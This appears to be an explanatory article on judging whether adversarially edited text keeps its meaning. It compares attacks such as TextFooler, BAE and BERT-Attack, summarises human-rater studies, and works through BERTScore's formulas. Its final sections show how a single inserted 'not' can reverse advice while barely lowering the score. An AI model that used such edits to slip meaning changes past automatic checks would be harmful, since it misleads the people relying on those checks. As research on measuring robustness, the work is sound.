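# Measuring whether adversarially edited text keeps its meaning: BERTScore, readability indices and grammar-error counts

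## What an adversarial edit is supposed to preserve

An adversarial edit changes a text so that a language system gives a wrong output, while the text still means the same thing to a human reader. Researchers use these edits to measure the robustness of systems such as translation programs, fact-checkers, general-purpose chatbots and sentiment classifiers, which sort reviews into positive and negative. If a classifier calls a film review negative but switches to positive after someone changes one letter, it was relying on something other than the review's meaning. The original text is the text before the edit, and the attacked text is the text after it. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that fool the model while meeting the researchers' stated constraints.

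Most of the difficulty lies in those constraints. An automated attack can produce thousands of edited texts in a run, far more than anyone will read, so researchers usually score them with a program. Whether those scores can replace a reader's judgment depends first on what the edit has to preserve, which researchers have defined in several ways.

### Kinds of edit

Adversarial edits are usually classified by the size of the unit they change. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) gives the simplest version, which has character, word and sentence levels.

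Character edits include typos, swapped letters and look-alike symbols. In *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of attacked texts, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) give the example of "foolish" changed to "fo01ish". A reader recognises the word at once, but a language model may not, because it receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A small change of spelling can split a familiar word into rare pieces, as Tran (2026) explains in *perturber*, a software catalogue of 68 edits that range from typos and layout changes to paraphrases.

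Word edits replace, add or delete whole words, and most swap in a synonym. In an example from *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on a review line from negative to positive when "this just felt like it did" became "this simply felt like it did".

A paraphrase restructures a sentence, for example by changing "The match was cancelled because of snow" to "Snow forced the organisers to call off the match." A full rewrite goes further, because a language model composes a new text from the old one. "Battery died after two days. Avoid." might become "I had hoped for more from this phone, but the battery failed within two days and I cannot recommend it." The verdict is the same, but the rewrite adds that the product is a phone and that the reviewer had hoped for more.

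Adversarial edits vary widely in how much text they change. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) compares several attacks by dividing the number of character changes by the average length of the original and edited texts. The result was below 1% for typo-style attacks and above 130% for an attack that rewrites the style of a passage. One can argue that a typo is too small to have altered the message, though this argument fails for some small changes, as shown later. It doesn't apply to a rewrite at all, so a person or a program has to compare the two texts. Xu and colleagues had the target model write the edits itself, with an instruction to keep the meaning unchanged, and still added an automatic filter to discard texts whose meaning had changed.

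### Why the correct answer has to stay the same

Suppose a translation program receives "he's very adversarial" and an attacker changes this to "he's very friendly". The translation changes completely, as it should. The pair comes from Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, who point out that an evaluation which looks only at the output would count this as a successful attack. They propose that an edit should preserve meaning on the input side and destroy it on the output side, and they turn the proposal into arithmetic. Let *s* be the similarity between the original and the attacked input, from 0 to 1. Let *d* be the fraction by which the translation's score against a correct reference translation falls after the edit, with *d* set to 0 if the score does not fall. The attack counts as a success when

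*s* + *d* > 1,

which is the same as *d* > 1 − *s*: the edit has done more damage to the output than to the input. If the translation score drops from 50 to 30, *d* is 0.4. With *s* at 0.9 the sum is 1.3 and the attack counts; with *s* at 0.5 the sum is 0.9 and it does not. The weak point is *s*. A similarity score that gave "friendly" for "adversarial" a 0.9 would let the worthless attack straight through.

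Classification has a simpler form of the same problem. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) includes the sentence "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and an edited version that begins "I can't say". The edit adds only an apostrophe and one letter, but it changes the correct answer from positive to negative, and the study updates the answer to match. An attacker who kept "positive" as the correct answer would count every correct classification of the edited sentence as a failure, so classifiers that handle negation better would look less robust.

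When the meaning does survive, a changed answer is evidence against the model. Tran gives a few examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The edits changed only the text of the question, not the answer options, and some were as slight as a doubled space or a typo, yet they turned correct answers wrong. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each tested model but barely moved average accuracy, because it corrected about as many answers as it broke. Tran's evidence that the questions kept their meaning is also automated, since it comes from a large language model prompted to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

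### Four constraints

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the most widely useful definition of a successful attack, which separates the attack's goal from its constraints. The goal is a yes-or-no condition on the model's output, such as "the classifier gives any wrong label" or "the translation contains a particular word". Each constraint is a yes-or-no condition on the pair of original and edited texts. An attack succeeds only if it meets the goal and every constraint that applies.

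Morris and colleagues name four families of constraint and illustrate a violation of each using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The attacked text is grammatical | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
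| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not guess that someone altered the text | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Most of these examples break one constraint but satisfy others. The winter version is flawless English and differs from the original by a few letters, but it is no longer a compliment. "I compares thee" is ungrammatical but keeps the whole message. The garbled version scores badly on overlap, but a patient reader can still recover the line. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but the modern colloquialism next to "thee" makes the edit obvious. A good result on one constraint is therefore no evidence about another, so neither correct grammar nor a small edit distance (the number of character changes between two texts) shows that the meaning survived.

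The constraints on an edit depend on the attacker's situation. Someone who wants a plagiarised essay to pass a plagiarism checker needs grammatical prose. Someone who distributes pirated documents can ignore non-suspicion, since readers know the file has been tampered with and do not mind. The constraints also vary by attack method. Morris and colleagues list misspelling attacks as not claimed to be grammatical, and paraphrase attacks as not claimed to overlap with the original text. Nearly all methods are said to preserve meaning.

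### Meaning, label, tone and fluency

A paper may report that an attack "preserves semantics" after checking any of several properties. Meaning preservation, strictly, means that the attacked text has the same content as the original. Label preservation means that the correct answer to the task, such as "positive review", is unchanged. Label preservation is usually the weaker property, since two texts with the same content normally deserve the same answer, but texts with different content often do too. For example, a fact-checker should label both "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid" false, although they are different claims.

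Much of the best human checking in the field tests whether an attacked text keeps its label. Wang and colleagues showed each attacked text to five annotators and kept it only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original one. They say this ensures that the semantic content survives, but that claim is too strong, because a review praising a film's acting could become one praising its music and still pass. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, are more careful. They call an attacked text "valid" if people give it the original's label, and ask separately whether the meaning survived. Their participants gave the wrong label to 28% of attacked texts, against 11% of originals. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, deliberately don't require equivalent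 meaning. Their model-written rewrites shift the emphasis of a claim, so they require only that a rewrite not change whether the claim is true. They also don't filter with BERTScore, because it often gives low scores to rewrites that pass this test.

For most tasks, an attack must preserve the correct label to be informative, and preserving meaning is a safe way to do that. Morris and colleagues found an exception in the task of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the passage's meaning but may well change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern, in which case a classifier that changes its answer is correct. The exception covers any task whose answer depends on wording as well as content.

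Abuse detection is such a task, and a much more common one. Consider the comment "Only an idiot could have written this report", rewritten as "I think this report needed a more experienced author." The rewrite keeps the low opinion of the author but drops the insult. It is a fair test of a classifier that decides whether the commenter liked the report, since both comments are negative. It is useless as an attack on an abuse filter, which should flag the first comment and let the second through. People can see this without agreeing on whether contempt is part of what the first comment means. Similarly, Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a real attacker's hate speech fails at its purpose if readers no longer perceive it as hateful, whether or not it gets past the detector.

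Tone can also change while the task stays the same. Some edits in Tran's catalogue put a persona or a show of emotion before a question, such as "I'm really eager to know". Adding that phrase to a question about the capital of France doesn't change the answer. But Tran's language-model judge tended to rate these edits as changing the message, and Tran considers that a reasonable reading. An evaluator has to decide beforehand whether tone counts as part of the meaning.

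Fluency and naturalness are separate from meaning. Text is fluent if it reads as smooth, correct language, and natural if a reader would believe that a person wrote it. *Breaking BERT* (2025) illustrates the difference with the tweet "I have been dying for those!!" Replacing "dying" with "laughing" loses the meaning but leaves the words correctly spelled, while another version keeps the meaning but contains a spelling mistake. Some rating scales combine meaning with fluency and naturalness. On the six-level scale that Michel and colleagues gave their human judges, a pair with equal meaning gets the top score of 5 only if both sentences are also well-formed, and gets a 4 if some expressions are unnatural. A 4 therefore doesn't indicate lost meaning, but an average over many texts will hide this.

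### Proxy metrics

A proxy metric is a computable score that researchers use in place of the property they want to know about. Several of the proxies for meaning rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a text, and training tends to give similar lists to words and texts that occur in similar contexts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

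cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where the top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, because one is a stretched copy of the other. The lists (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and score 0. When each embedding stands for a whole text, the result is sentence-embedding similarity. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, note that its value depends on the model that produces the embeddings and on how that model condenses a sentence into one list, so a score of 0.9 from one model need not equal 0.9 from another.

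Work on adversarial edits often uses three proxies. BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by matching each token of one to its closest token in the other, using embeddings that take the surrounding words into account. Flesch Reading Ease scores readability from average sentence length and average syllables per word. A grammar-error count is the number of faults that a checking program such as LanguageTool finds in a text. The relevant count is of introduced errors, which appear in the attacked text but not in the original.

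Only BERTScore compares the content of the two texts. Readability indices and grammar-error counts are calculated for each text separately, and researchers then compare the results. If an edit replaces "The drug is safe for children" with "The soup is cold at breakfast", the Flesch score stays the same because both sentences have six words and seven syllables, and the grammar-error count stays at zero.

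In practice, papers report these scores side by side in results tables. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack that needs few queries to its target, reports sentence-embedding similarity and the increase in grammatical errors. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), on detectors of machine-written text, reports the attack success rate, sentence-embedding similarity and the change in Flesch Reading Ease. The column labels can be misleading. *BitHydra* (2025) studies an attack on a model's stored parameters, so it evaluates the model's outputs. It uses LanguageTool errors per word "to evaluate semantic correctness", which a grammar checker does not assess.

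A constraint is either met or not, so researchers who use a proxy metric also need a threshold, the score at which they take the metric to show that meaning is preserved. The threshold strongly affects how often an attack counts as successful. When Morris and colleagues tightened theirs to match human judgment and added a grammar check, attack success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points.

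### Four test sentences

This example shows what each proxy responds to. S0 is the original text, and the other three are possible attacked texts.

| | Sentence | Same meaning as S0? | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | The drug is safe for children. | – | Yes |
| S1 | The drug is not safe for children. | No, the opposite | Yes |
| S2 | The medication is harmless for pediatric patients. | Yes, nearly | Yes |
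| S3 | The drug are safe for children. | Yes | No |

S1 is S0 with one word added, and a parent who acted on the wrong one could do serious harm. S2 shares only "the", "is" and "for" with S0 but gives the same advice. Their meanings differ slightly, since "harmless" is a little stronger than "safe" and a pediatric patient is a child under medical care, but few readers would object to the substitution in ordinary use. S3 has one introduced error, but no competent reader would misunderstand it.

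S1 and S3 share far more words with S0 than S2 does, but only S1 differs from S0 in meaning. Whether an edit preserves the label depends, as before, on the task. If a program sorts sentences by topic, all four belong under medicine, and even S1 would be a legitimate edit. If it extracts safety advice, S1 reverses the correct answer.

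## How human readers judge attacked text

A proxy metric stands in for a reader's judgment, so it makes sense to check it by asking readers, but their answers differ between studies. Readers in one study found the output of an attack called BERT-Attack almost as good as the original texts, while readers in another thought it lost most of the meaning. This is partly because the researchers asked different questions, showed readers different material and chose different texts.

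### The question and the display

Suppose a rater compares two copies of a 200-word restaurant review, one of which changes "the waiter was attentive" to "the waiter was anxious". A rater asked whether the texts are similar can reasonably say yes, since 199 of the words are the same. To judge whether the change preserves the meaning, the rater has to find the changed word and compare it with the original, and the answer is no. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, think this explains much of the favourable human evaluation in papers that introduce attacks, because they expect raters given two long documents and a question about similarity to ignore the details. They did not test this by putting both questions to the same raters, but it led them to show raters only the passage around the change, with the changed word highlighted.

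Readers can misunderstand even an explicit question about meaning. In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) whether replacing one word with another preserves the meaning of a sentence. Many said that swapping "good" and "bad" does, presumably because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added an example and a note stressing that the question was about meaning. They also included four test pairs, such as "help" and "hindrance" or "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who answered these strangely.

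Raters can judge the clarity or naturalness of attacked text on its own, but they need the original to judge whether the meaning was preserved. For example, "The drug is not safe for children" is clear, grammatical and natural, but a rater who sees only that sentence cannot tell that the original meant the opposite. When raters assign labels, it is safer to show them only the attacked text, because a rater who has just read the original may carry its label over.

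### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues used both displays. They ran nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers for film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp, using only texts of 50 words or fewer. They recruited 178 of their 378 participants through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks, and the rest through Prolific, a paid survey platform.

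Each participant first read five attacked texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. They labelled each text as positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw four other attacked texts next to their originals and answered whether each had kept its original meaning, choosing "No", "Somehow", "Almost" or "Yes", scored from 1 to 4.

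| Attack | Correct label (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Meaning clear (1–4) | Judged computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2 | 2.67 | 3.06 | 46.5 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 2.58 | 2.70 | 59.1 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 | 2.72 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 2.09 | 2.71 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 65.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 63.9 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 1.99 | 2.34 | 68.5 |
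| BAE | 55.4 | 1.7 | 2.64 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 1.7 | 2.88 | 55.9 |
| All attacked texts | 71.86 | 2.11 | 2.60 | 60.33 |
| Original texts | 88.78 | – | 3.44 | 21.43 |

The attacks reduced the share of texts that readers labelled correctly by about 17 percentage points on average, but the loss varied widely between attacks. Readers of BAE and CLARE texts did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time because there were only two labels. The researchers found no significant difference in labelling between the originals and the texts attacked with FGA, IGA, Kuleshov or TextFooler.

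Even those four attacks averaged below 3, or "Almost", on meaning preservation. Kuleshov's texts kept their label nearly as often as those of any other attack, but their meaning score was slightly below average. The overall score of 2.11 is close to "Somehow". The scores are more useful for comparing attacks than as absolute measures, because the questionnaire had no control pairs, such as careful human paraphrases, to show what a good edit would score.

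BAE and CLARE choose words with a masked language model, which learns to fill a gap from the words around it. In "The film was ___", "superb" and "dull" fit equally well. Edited sentences therefore tend to read smoothly even when their meaning has changed. CLARE had the second-highest clarity score of the nine attacks and aroused less suspicion than average, but it tied for last on meaning. If readers had seen its texts only in isolation and rated only their quality, CLARE would have ranked among the best.

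Participants were more suspicious of less clear texts, judging 87% of the attacked texts with the lowest clarity rating to be computer-altered, against 26% of those with the highest. They were also fairly good at locating the edits, finding 52% of the changed words when told how many there were. The published counts of edit sizes suggest that random picks would have found between a fifth and a quarter.

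Question wording may explain some odd grammar results in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The questionnaire asked whether a text shown alone respected the rules of grammar, but for a pair it asked whether the attacked text introduced errors, so "yes" meant good grammar in the first case and errors in the second. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that BERT-Attack had the fewest errors when its texts were shown alone (23.7%) and the most in pairs (55.4%), while CLARE went from the most (53.8%) to the fewest (16.4%). They also report that texts with perceived errors aroused less suspicion than texts without. These results would make sense if the analysis counted "yes" to the first question as a report of errors. The published figures don't show whether it did, but the raw answers are public. Until someone checks them, it would be unwise to conclude that readers' sense of grammar has no bearing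 on their suspicion.

### Why BERT-Attack did better in its own paper

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced this attack in *BERT-ATTACK* and had three annotators evaluate it. The annotators saw 100 original and 100 attacked texts from each of two datasets. IMDB contains film reviews, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average semantic score was 3.9 for attacked film reviews and 4.1 for the originals. For MNLI, it was 3.7 for attacked texts and 3.9 for the originals.

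Dyrmishi's participants gave the same attack 2.07 out of 4, just over a third of the way up a four-point scale. If the semantic score of 3.9 uses the same five-point scale as the grammar ratings in the same paper, it is nearly three-quarters of the way up, so the difference in scales does not explain the gap.

Small panels are common in this literature. Of the fifteen attack papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues tabulate, eight used between two and six people and three used none. A small panel makes an average less reliable but does not by itself raise it, though other differences between the two studies could.

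The most concrete difference between the two studies is the share of words changed. In the *BERT-ATTACK* experiments, the IMDB reviews averaged 215 words and the attack changed 4.4% of them, or about nine words. Dyrmishi's texts had at most 50 words, and the researchers deliberately spread their sample over edit sizes of up to 40% of the words. From their counts, the attack had replaced about a quarter of the words in the BERT-Attack texts used in the side-by-side test. Nine replacements leave most sentences of a long review intact but probably affect every sentence of a 36-word one. Dyrmishi's participants gave lower meaning scores as the share of changed words rose, so the sampling alone would have lowered the result. The meaning score of 2.07 therefore describes heavy edits to short texts better than it describes the attack's typical output.

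The questions probably differed too. Li and colleagues do not give the wording of theirs, but they also report semantic scores for the original texts. An original compared with itself should get full marks, so a score of 4.1 suggests that the annotators rated each text alone, perhaps for how much sense it made. That would be closer to Dyrmishi's clarity rating than to the meaning rating. The difference in questions cannot fully explain the results, because BERT-Attack also did badly on clarity, scoring 2.40 against 3.44 for originals. The two teams may also have run slightly different versions of the attack, since Dyrmishi's team used the one in TextAttack, a software library of attacks.

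The annotators' labels in *BERT-ATTACK* give reason to doubt its semantic score. On MNLI, their accuracy fell from 90% on the original texts to 70% on the attacked ones. Li and colleagues point out that the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, so changing a shared word makes the correct answer harder to find. The attacked texts had therefore lost meaning that the task depends on, yet the semantic score fell by only 0.2.

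### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues had people rate individual word replacements instead of whole documents. They attacked classifiers of news articles and Yelp reviews with four of the same methods, then collected 100 replacements per attack as word pairs without context and another 100 inside a window of 11 words. Ten workers rated each pair without context, and five rated each pair in context. They rated whether the change preserves the meaning on a scale from 1 ("Strongly disagree") to 7 ("Strongly agree"), with 4 as neutral.

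| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, words in context | Replacements above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Every average rating is on the "disagree" side of the scale. Context changed the scores most for PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. When a word has several senses, PWWS often picks a synonym for the wrong one. For example, "accusation" is a synonym of "charge", but not in "free of charge". For BERT-Attack and BAE, which choose words to suit the sentence, context raised the scores slightly, but they stayed low.

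These ratings agree only partly with sentence-embedding similarity, one of the proxies. Over all 400 replacements in context, a higher similarity went with a higher chance of approval. But workers rejected BAE's replacements and rated them lower than BERT-Attack's, even though BAE has the stricter threshold. It accepts an edit only if its similarity to the original is at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack requires just 0.2.

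An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them would be acceptable. They counted a replacement as valid if its average rating reached 5, "Somewhat agree". If a share *p* of an attack's replacements is valid and the attack changes *i* words, the chance that all are valid is

*p*<sup>*i*</sup>,

provided that the replacements are independent. With *p* at 0.24, as for TextFooler, the chance is 24% for one change, about 6% for two and about 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack really changed, they arrived at roughly 4% valid attacks for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

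The claim rests on a calculation, since no one in the study rated a complete attacked text. The researchers acknowledge that replacements in the same text are not independent, but they believe their estimate is generous, partly because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the whole. The estimate could instead be too low if good replacements cluster in certain texts. If any synonym worked in a quarter of texts and none worked in the rest, a quarter of attacks would be valid however many words they changed, while the formula would predict almost none. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although most of the individual replacements clearly failed.

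Hauser estimates that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks preserve meaning, while Dyrmishi's participants judged that 86% keep their label. The texts and raters differed, but the figures do not conflict, because keeping the label is a weaker requirement than preserving meaning.

### Attacks written by people

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attack programs are just bad at choosing words. The study asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words in IMDB reviews, without adding or deleting any. The workers saw the classifier's response after each attempt, and colours marked the words that affected it most. When they could make any substitutions, they fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews. When they also had to preserve the meaning and the grammar, this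 fell to 49%, and a separate group of researchers with experience in the field did even worse.

New raters then judged the sentiment of each text on a five-point scale. Only 58% of the workers' successful attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for a genetic search algorithm and 82% each for BAE and SememePSO. When the workers failed to fool the classifier, 90% of their edited reviews kept the original sentiment. Many workers seem to have fooled the classifier by changing what the review said, despite instructions not to. An editor's intention to preserve meaning is therefore weak evidence that the meaning survived, which is a reason to use raters who did not write the edits.

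The programs' high scores should be interpreted carefully. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to say "neatest" instead of "dullest", which reversed the sentence's meaning. Raters still gave the review 1.0, the most negative score possible, because they read the whole review and the rest was scathing. BAE's texts likewise kept their sentiment 82% of the time in this study but only 55% in Dyrmishi's survey of short texts. Mozes and colleagues also excluded 80 texts whose average rating was exactly at the scale's midpoint, and edits may have blurred the sentiment of some of these.

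Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between the successful human attacks and the machine ones. The restriction to single-word substitutions may be the problem, because there is often no substitution that both fools the classifier and preserves the text's meaning and naturalness. The researchers suggest studying edits to whole phrases instead.

### What the "90%" in Adversarial GLUE counts

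The abstract by Wang and colleagues says that around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Their filtering removed about that share, with averages from 86% to 96% across five tasks, but people did not reject most of the removed texts.

Automatic filters first discarded any attacked text that did not fool all three of the models used to build the benchmark, and any word-level edit that changed more than 15% of the words. They removed 60% to 80% of the examples. Trained annotators then read the remaining texts. Around 30% to 40% of these failed the four-out-of-five agreement rule described earlier, and another 20% to 30% were discarded because the annotators agreed on a label other than the original.

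People therefore rejected between 50% and 70% of the texts they saw, or roughly 10 to 28 of every 100 that the attacks generated. A text that fools only one model fails the test of transfer between models, but its meaning may be intact. The rejection rate among the texts people read is not a reliable estimate either. The cap on changed words removed some of the worst edits, while the transfer test may have favored bad edits, since an edit that really turns a positive review negative will "fool" every competent model.

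Wang and colleagues also measured how well the annotators agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On the film-review task, kappa was 0.50 for attacks that insert typos and between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four other word-level attacks. Readers can usually reconstruct a misspelled word, but when a word is wrong they have to guess what the writer meant. Average kappa on that task rose from 0.26 to 0.52 after the filtering. Some increase was inevitable because the filter removed the texts the annotators disagreed on.

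### Suspicion, and how far readers agree

In most studies of suspicion, readers answer yes or no to whether a computer altered a text. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, instead collected about 3,000 ratings on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The sentences were Rotten Tomatoes reviews and versions of them produced by four attacks. Originals averaged 2.05 and attacked texts 2.42, so readers found the attacked texts only slightly more suspicious on average.

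When the ratings are converted back to a yes or no, the results depend heavily on the cutoff. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of attacked texts and 17% of originals. If every rating above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that the second cutoff brings their result for attacked texts closer to Dyrmishi's 60%. But it moves the result for originals much further from Dyrmishi's 21%, and neither cutoff reproduces both of the earlier figures.

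The ranking of attacks also varies between studies. Raters in this study found BAE the most suspicious of the four attacks and TextFooler among the least, but Dyrmishi's participants ranked the two in the opposite order. Tonni and colleagues could not identify the cause. They found that telling raters that most of the sentences were computer-altered raised the average rating from 2.35 to 2.60 but did not change the order of the attacks in their own ranking.

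Readers often disagreed about the same sentence. Three crowdworkers rated each of 315 sentences, and they were unanimous on 43. On average, ratings were 0.61 from the middle of the three ratings, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1.33 is the maximum possible for three raters on this scale. Three native English speakers among the researchers' colleagues disagreed about as much (0.65), so carelessness among the crowdworkers probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

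When readers disagree like this, even a perfect metric will match individual ratings imperfectly, so researchers need to average over several readers before they blame the metric for a mismatch. They also need to compare the metric with ratings of the property it is meant to measure. In this study, BERTScore's correlation with suspicion was just −0.09, which shows that researchers cannot use it to tell whether a text looks tampered with. The raters did not judge meaning, so the result is little evidence about whether BERTScore tracks it.

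### Where the evidence runs out

Most of these results come from short English reviews labelled positive or negative. Some studies use news articles or sentence pairs, but few cover contracts, medical advice or political claims, where one altered number or condition can matter more than the general tone. Dyrmishi and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to longer texts, to attacks that insert or delete words, or to languages with freer word order.

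The participants' level of English made little difference to how accurately they labelled attacked texts. People with limited proficiency were right on 72% of them and native speakers on 71%. Proficiency mattered more for finer judgments, with native speakers reporting introduced errors in 45% of the pairs they saw and people with limited proficiency in 32%.

The findings are also limited by the age of the attacks. All nine in Dyrmishi's survey date from 2018 to 2021 and swap individual words, which is why so many of the attacked texts contain a word that no reviewer would have chosen. A large language model can rewrite the whole passage in fluent prose, so the suspicion rates above are a poor guide to how readers would react to its output. Highlighting a changed word and asking raters about it also doesn't work when most of the words are new. Raters would instead have to compare the claims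 in the two texts, and they would need a rule for what counts as a change. Without one, two careful raters who understand the text the same way might still disagree about whether the "I had hoped for more" added to the earlier battery review is an invention.

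## How BERTScore is computed and what its numbers mean

BERTScore began as a way to grade machine translations and image captions against a human-written reference. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words and phrases that two texts share, so they penalise good paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use this example to argue for comparing embeddings instead of exact words. Researchers who study adversarial edits use the original text as the reference and score the attacked text against it.

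### From two texts to one score

The program works in five steps:

1. A tokenizer splits each text into tokens.
2. A language model reads each text separately and produces an embedding for every token, taking the surrounding words into account.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every token of one text and every token of the other. Six tokens against seven gives a table of 42 similarities.
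4. For each token, it keeps only the highest similarity, which belongs to the closest token in the other text.
5. It averages these highest similarities, once over the tokens of the original text and once over those of the attacked text, and combines the two averages.

Let *x* be the original text, with |*x*| tokens, and *y* the attacked text, with |*y*| tokens. The average over the original is called recall (*R*), and the average over the attacked text is precision (*P*):

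*R* = (1/|*x*|) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*j*</sub>)

*P* = (1/|*y*|) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> cos(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*j*</sub>)

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Recall falls when the attacked text leaves out something from the original, and precision falls when it adds something. F1 is an average of the two that lies closer to the lower one. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 because it performed reliably across their translation tests.

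BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each one with its closest counterpart even if that counterpart is already paired with another token. In "The drug is safe, safe, safe", all three copies of "safe" can match the single "safe" in the original. Zhang and colleagues also tried limiting how much each token can be reused, but this did not consistently improve results on translations. The formulas ignore token positions, so word order affects the score only through the embeddings, which change slightly when a word's neighbours change.

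Researchers can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a token *w* is its inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf(*w*) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain *w*)

In a set of 1,000 originals, a token that appears in 900 of them has a weight of about 0.1, and a token that appears in only one has a weight of about 6.9. Recall and precision then become weighted averages. The weighting helped in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests and made no difference or slightly hurt in others. It also needs a large set of texts. With a single pair, the original is the only reference text, so each of its tokens appears in 100% of the set, every weight is −log 1 = 0, and recall becomes zero divided by zero.

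### A worked example

The four sentences about drug safety show how the arithmetic works. The similarities are invented round numbers. Each word counts as one token, and the full stop doesn't count.

Start with S0, "The drug is safe for children", and S1, "The drug is not safe for children". Each of the six words in S0 finds its own copy in S1. Suppose these pairs have a similarity of 0.97. They fall short of 1 because the new word "not" slightly changes the embeddings of the words around it. Recall is therefore 0.970. In the other direction, six of the seven words in S1 match at 0.97, but "not" has no copy in S0. If its closest counterpart has a similarity of 0.80, precision is

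(6 × 0.97 + 0.80) / 7 = 0.946,

and F1 is 0.958.

In S3, "The drug are safe for children", five words match with a similarity of 0.97. If "are" matches "is" at 0.90, recall and precision are both (5 × 0.97 + 0.90) / 6 = 0.958, and so is F1. For S2, "The medication is harmless for pediatric patients", if every word in both sentences has a best match of 0.88, all three scores are 0.88.

| Attacked text | Recall | Precision | F1 | Same meaning as S0? |
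|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (adds "not") | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.958 | No, the opposite |
| S3 ("are" for "is") | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.958 | Yes |
| S2 (paraphrase) | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.880 | Yes, nearly |

With these numbers, the reversal of the safety advice (S1) gets the same F1 as a grammar slip, and the harmless paraphrase (S2) gets the lowest. A threshold of 0.95 would accept S1 and reject S2. The formula gives "not" no special treatment, but a real model might give "safe" a very different embedding after "not", which would lower the score of S1. The next section covers whether models do this in practice.

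### How length dilutes an edit

Because BERTScore is an average over tokens, one changed word matters less in a longer text. Suppose an attacker inserts one word into an original of *n* tokens. If the other tokens match at *m* and the inserted word's best match is *u*, precision is

*P* = *m* − (*m* − *u*) / (*n* + 1).

With *m* at 0.97 and *u* at 0.80, the inserted "not" lowers precision by 0.024 in the six-word sentence. In a 200-token text it lowers precision by 0.17/201, or about 0.0008, and F1 by about half of that. An attacker would have to insert about 33 such words into the longer text to lower its precision by 0.024. Inserting one "not" could therefore reverse a patient leaflet's advice on children with almost no effect on the leaflet's score.

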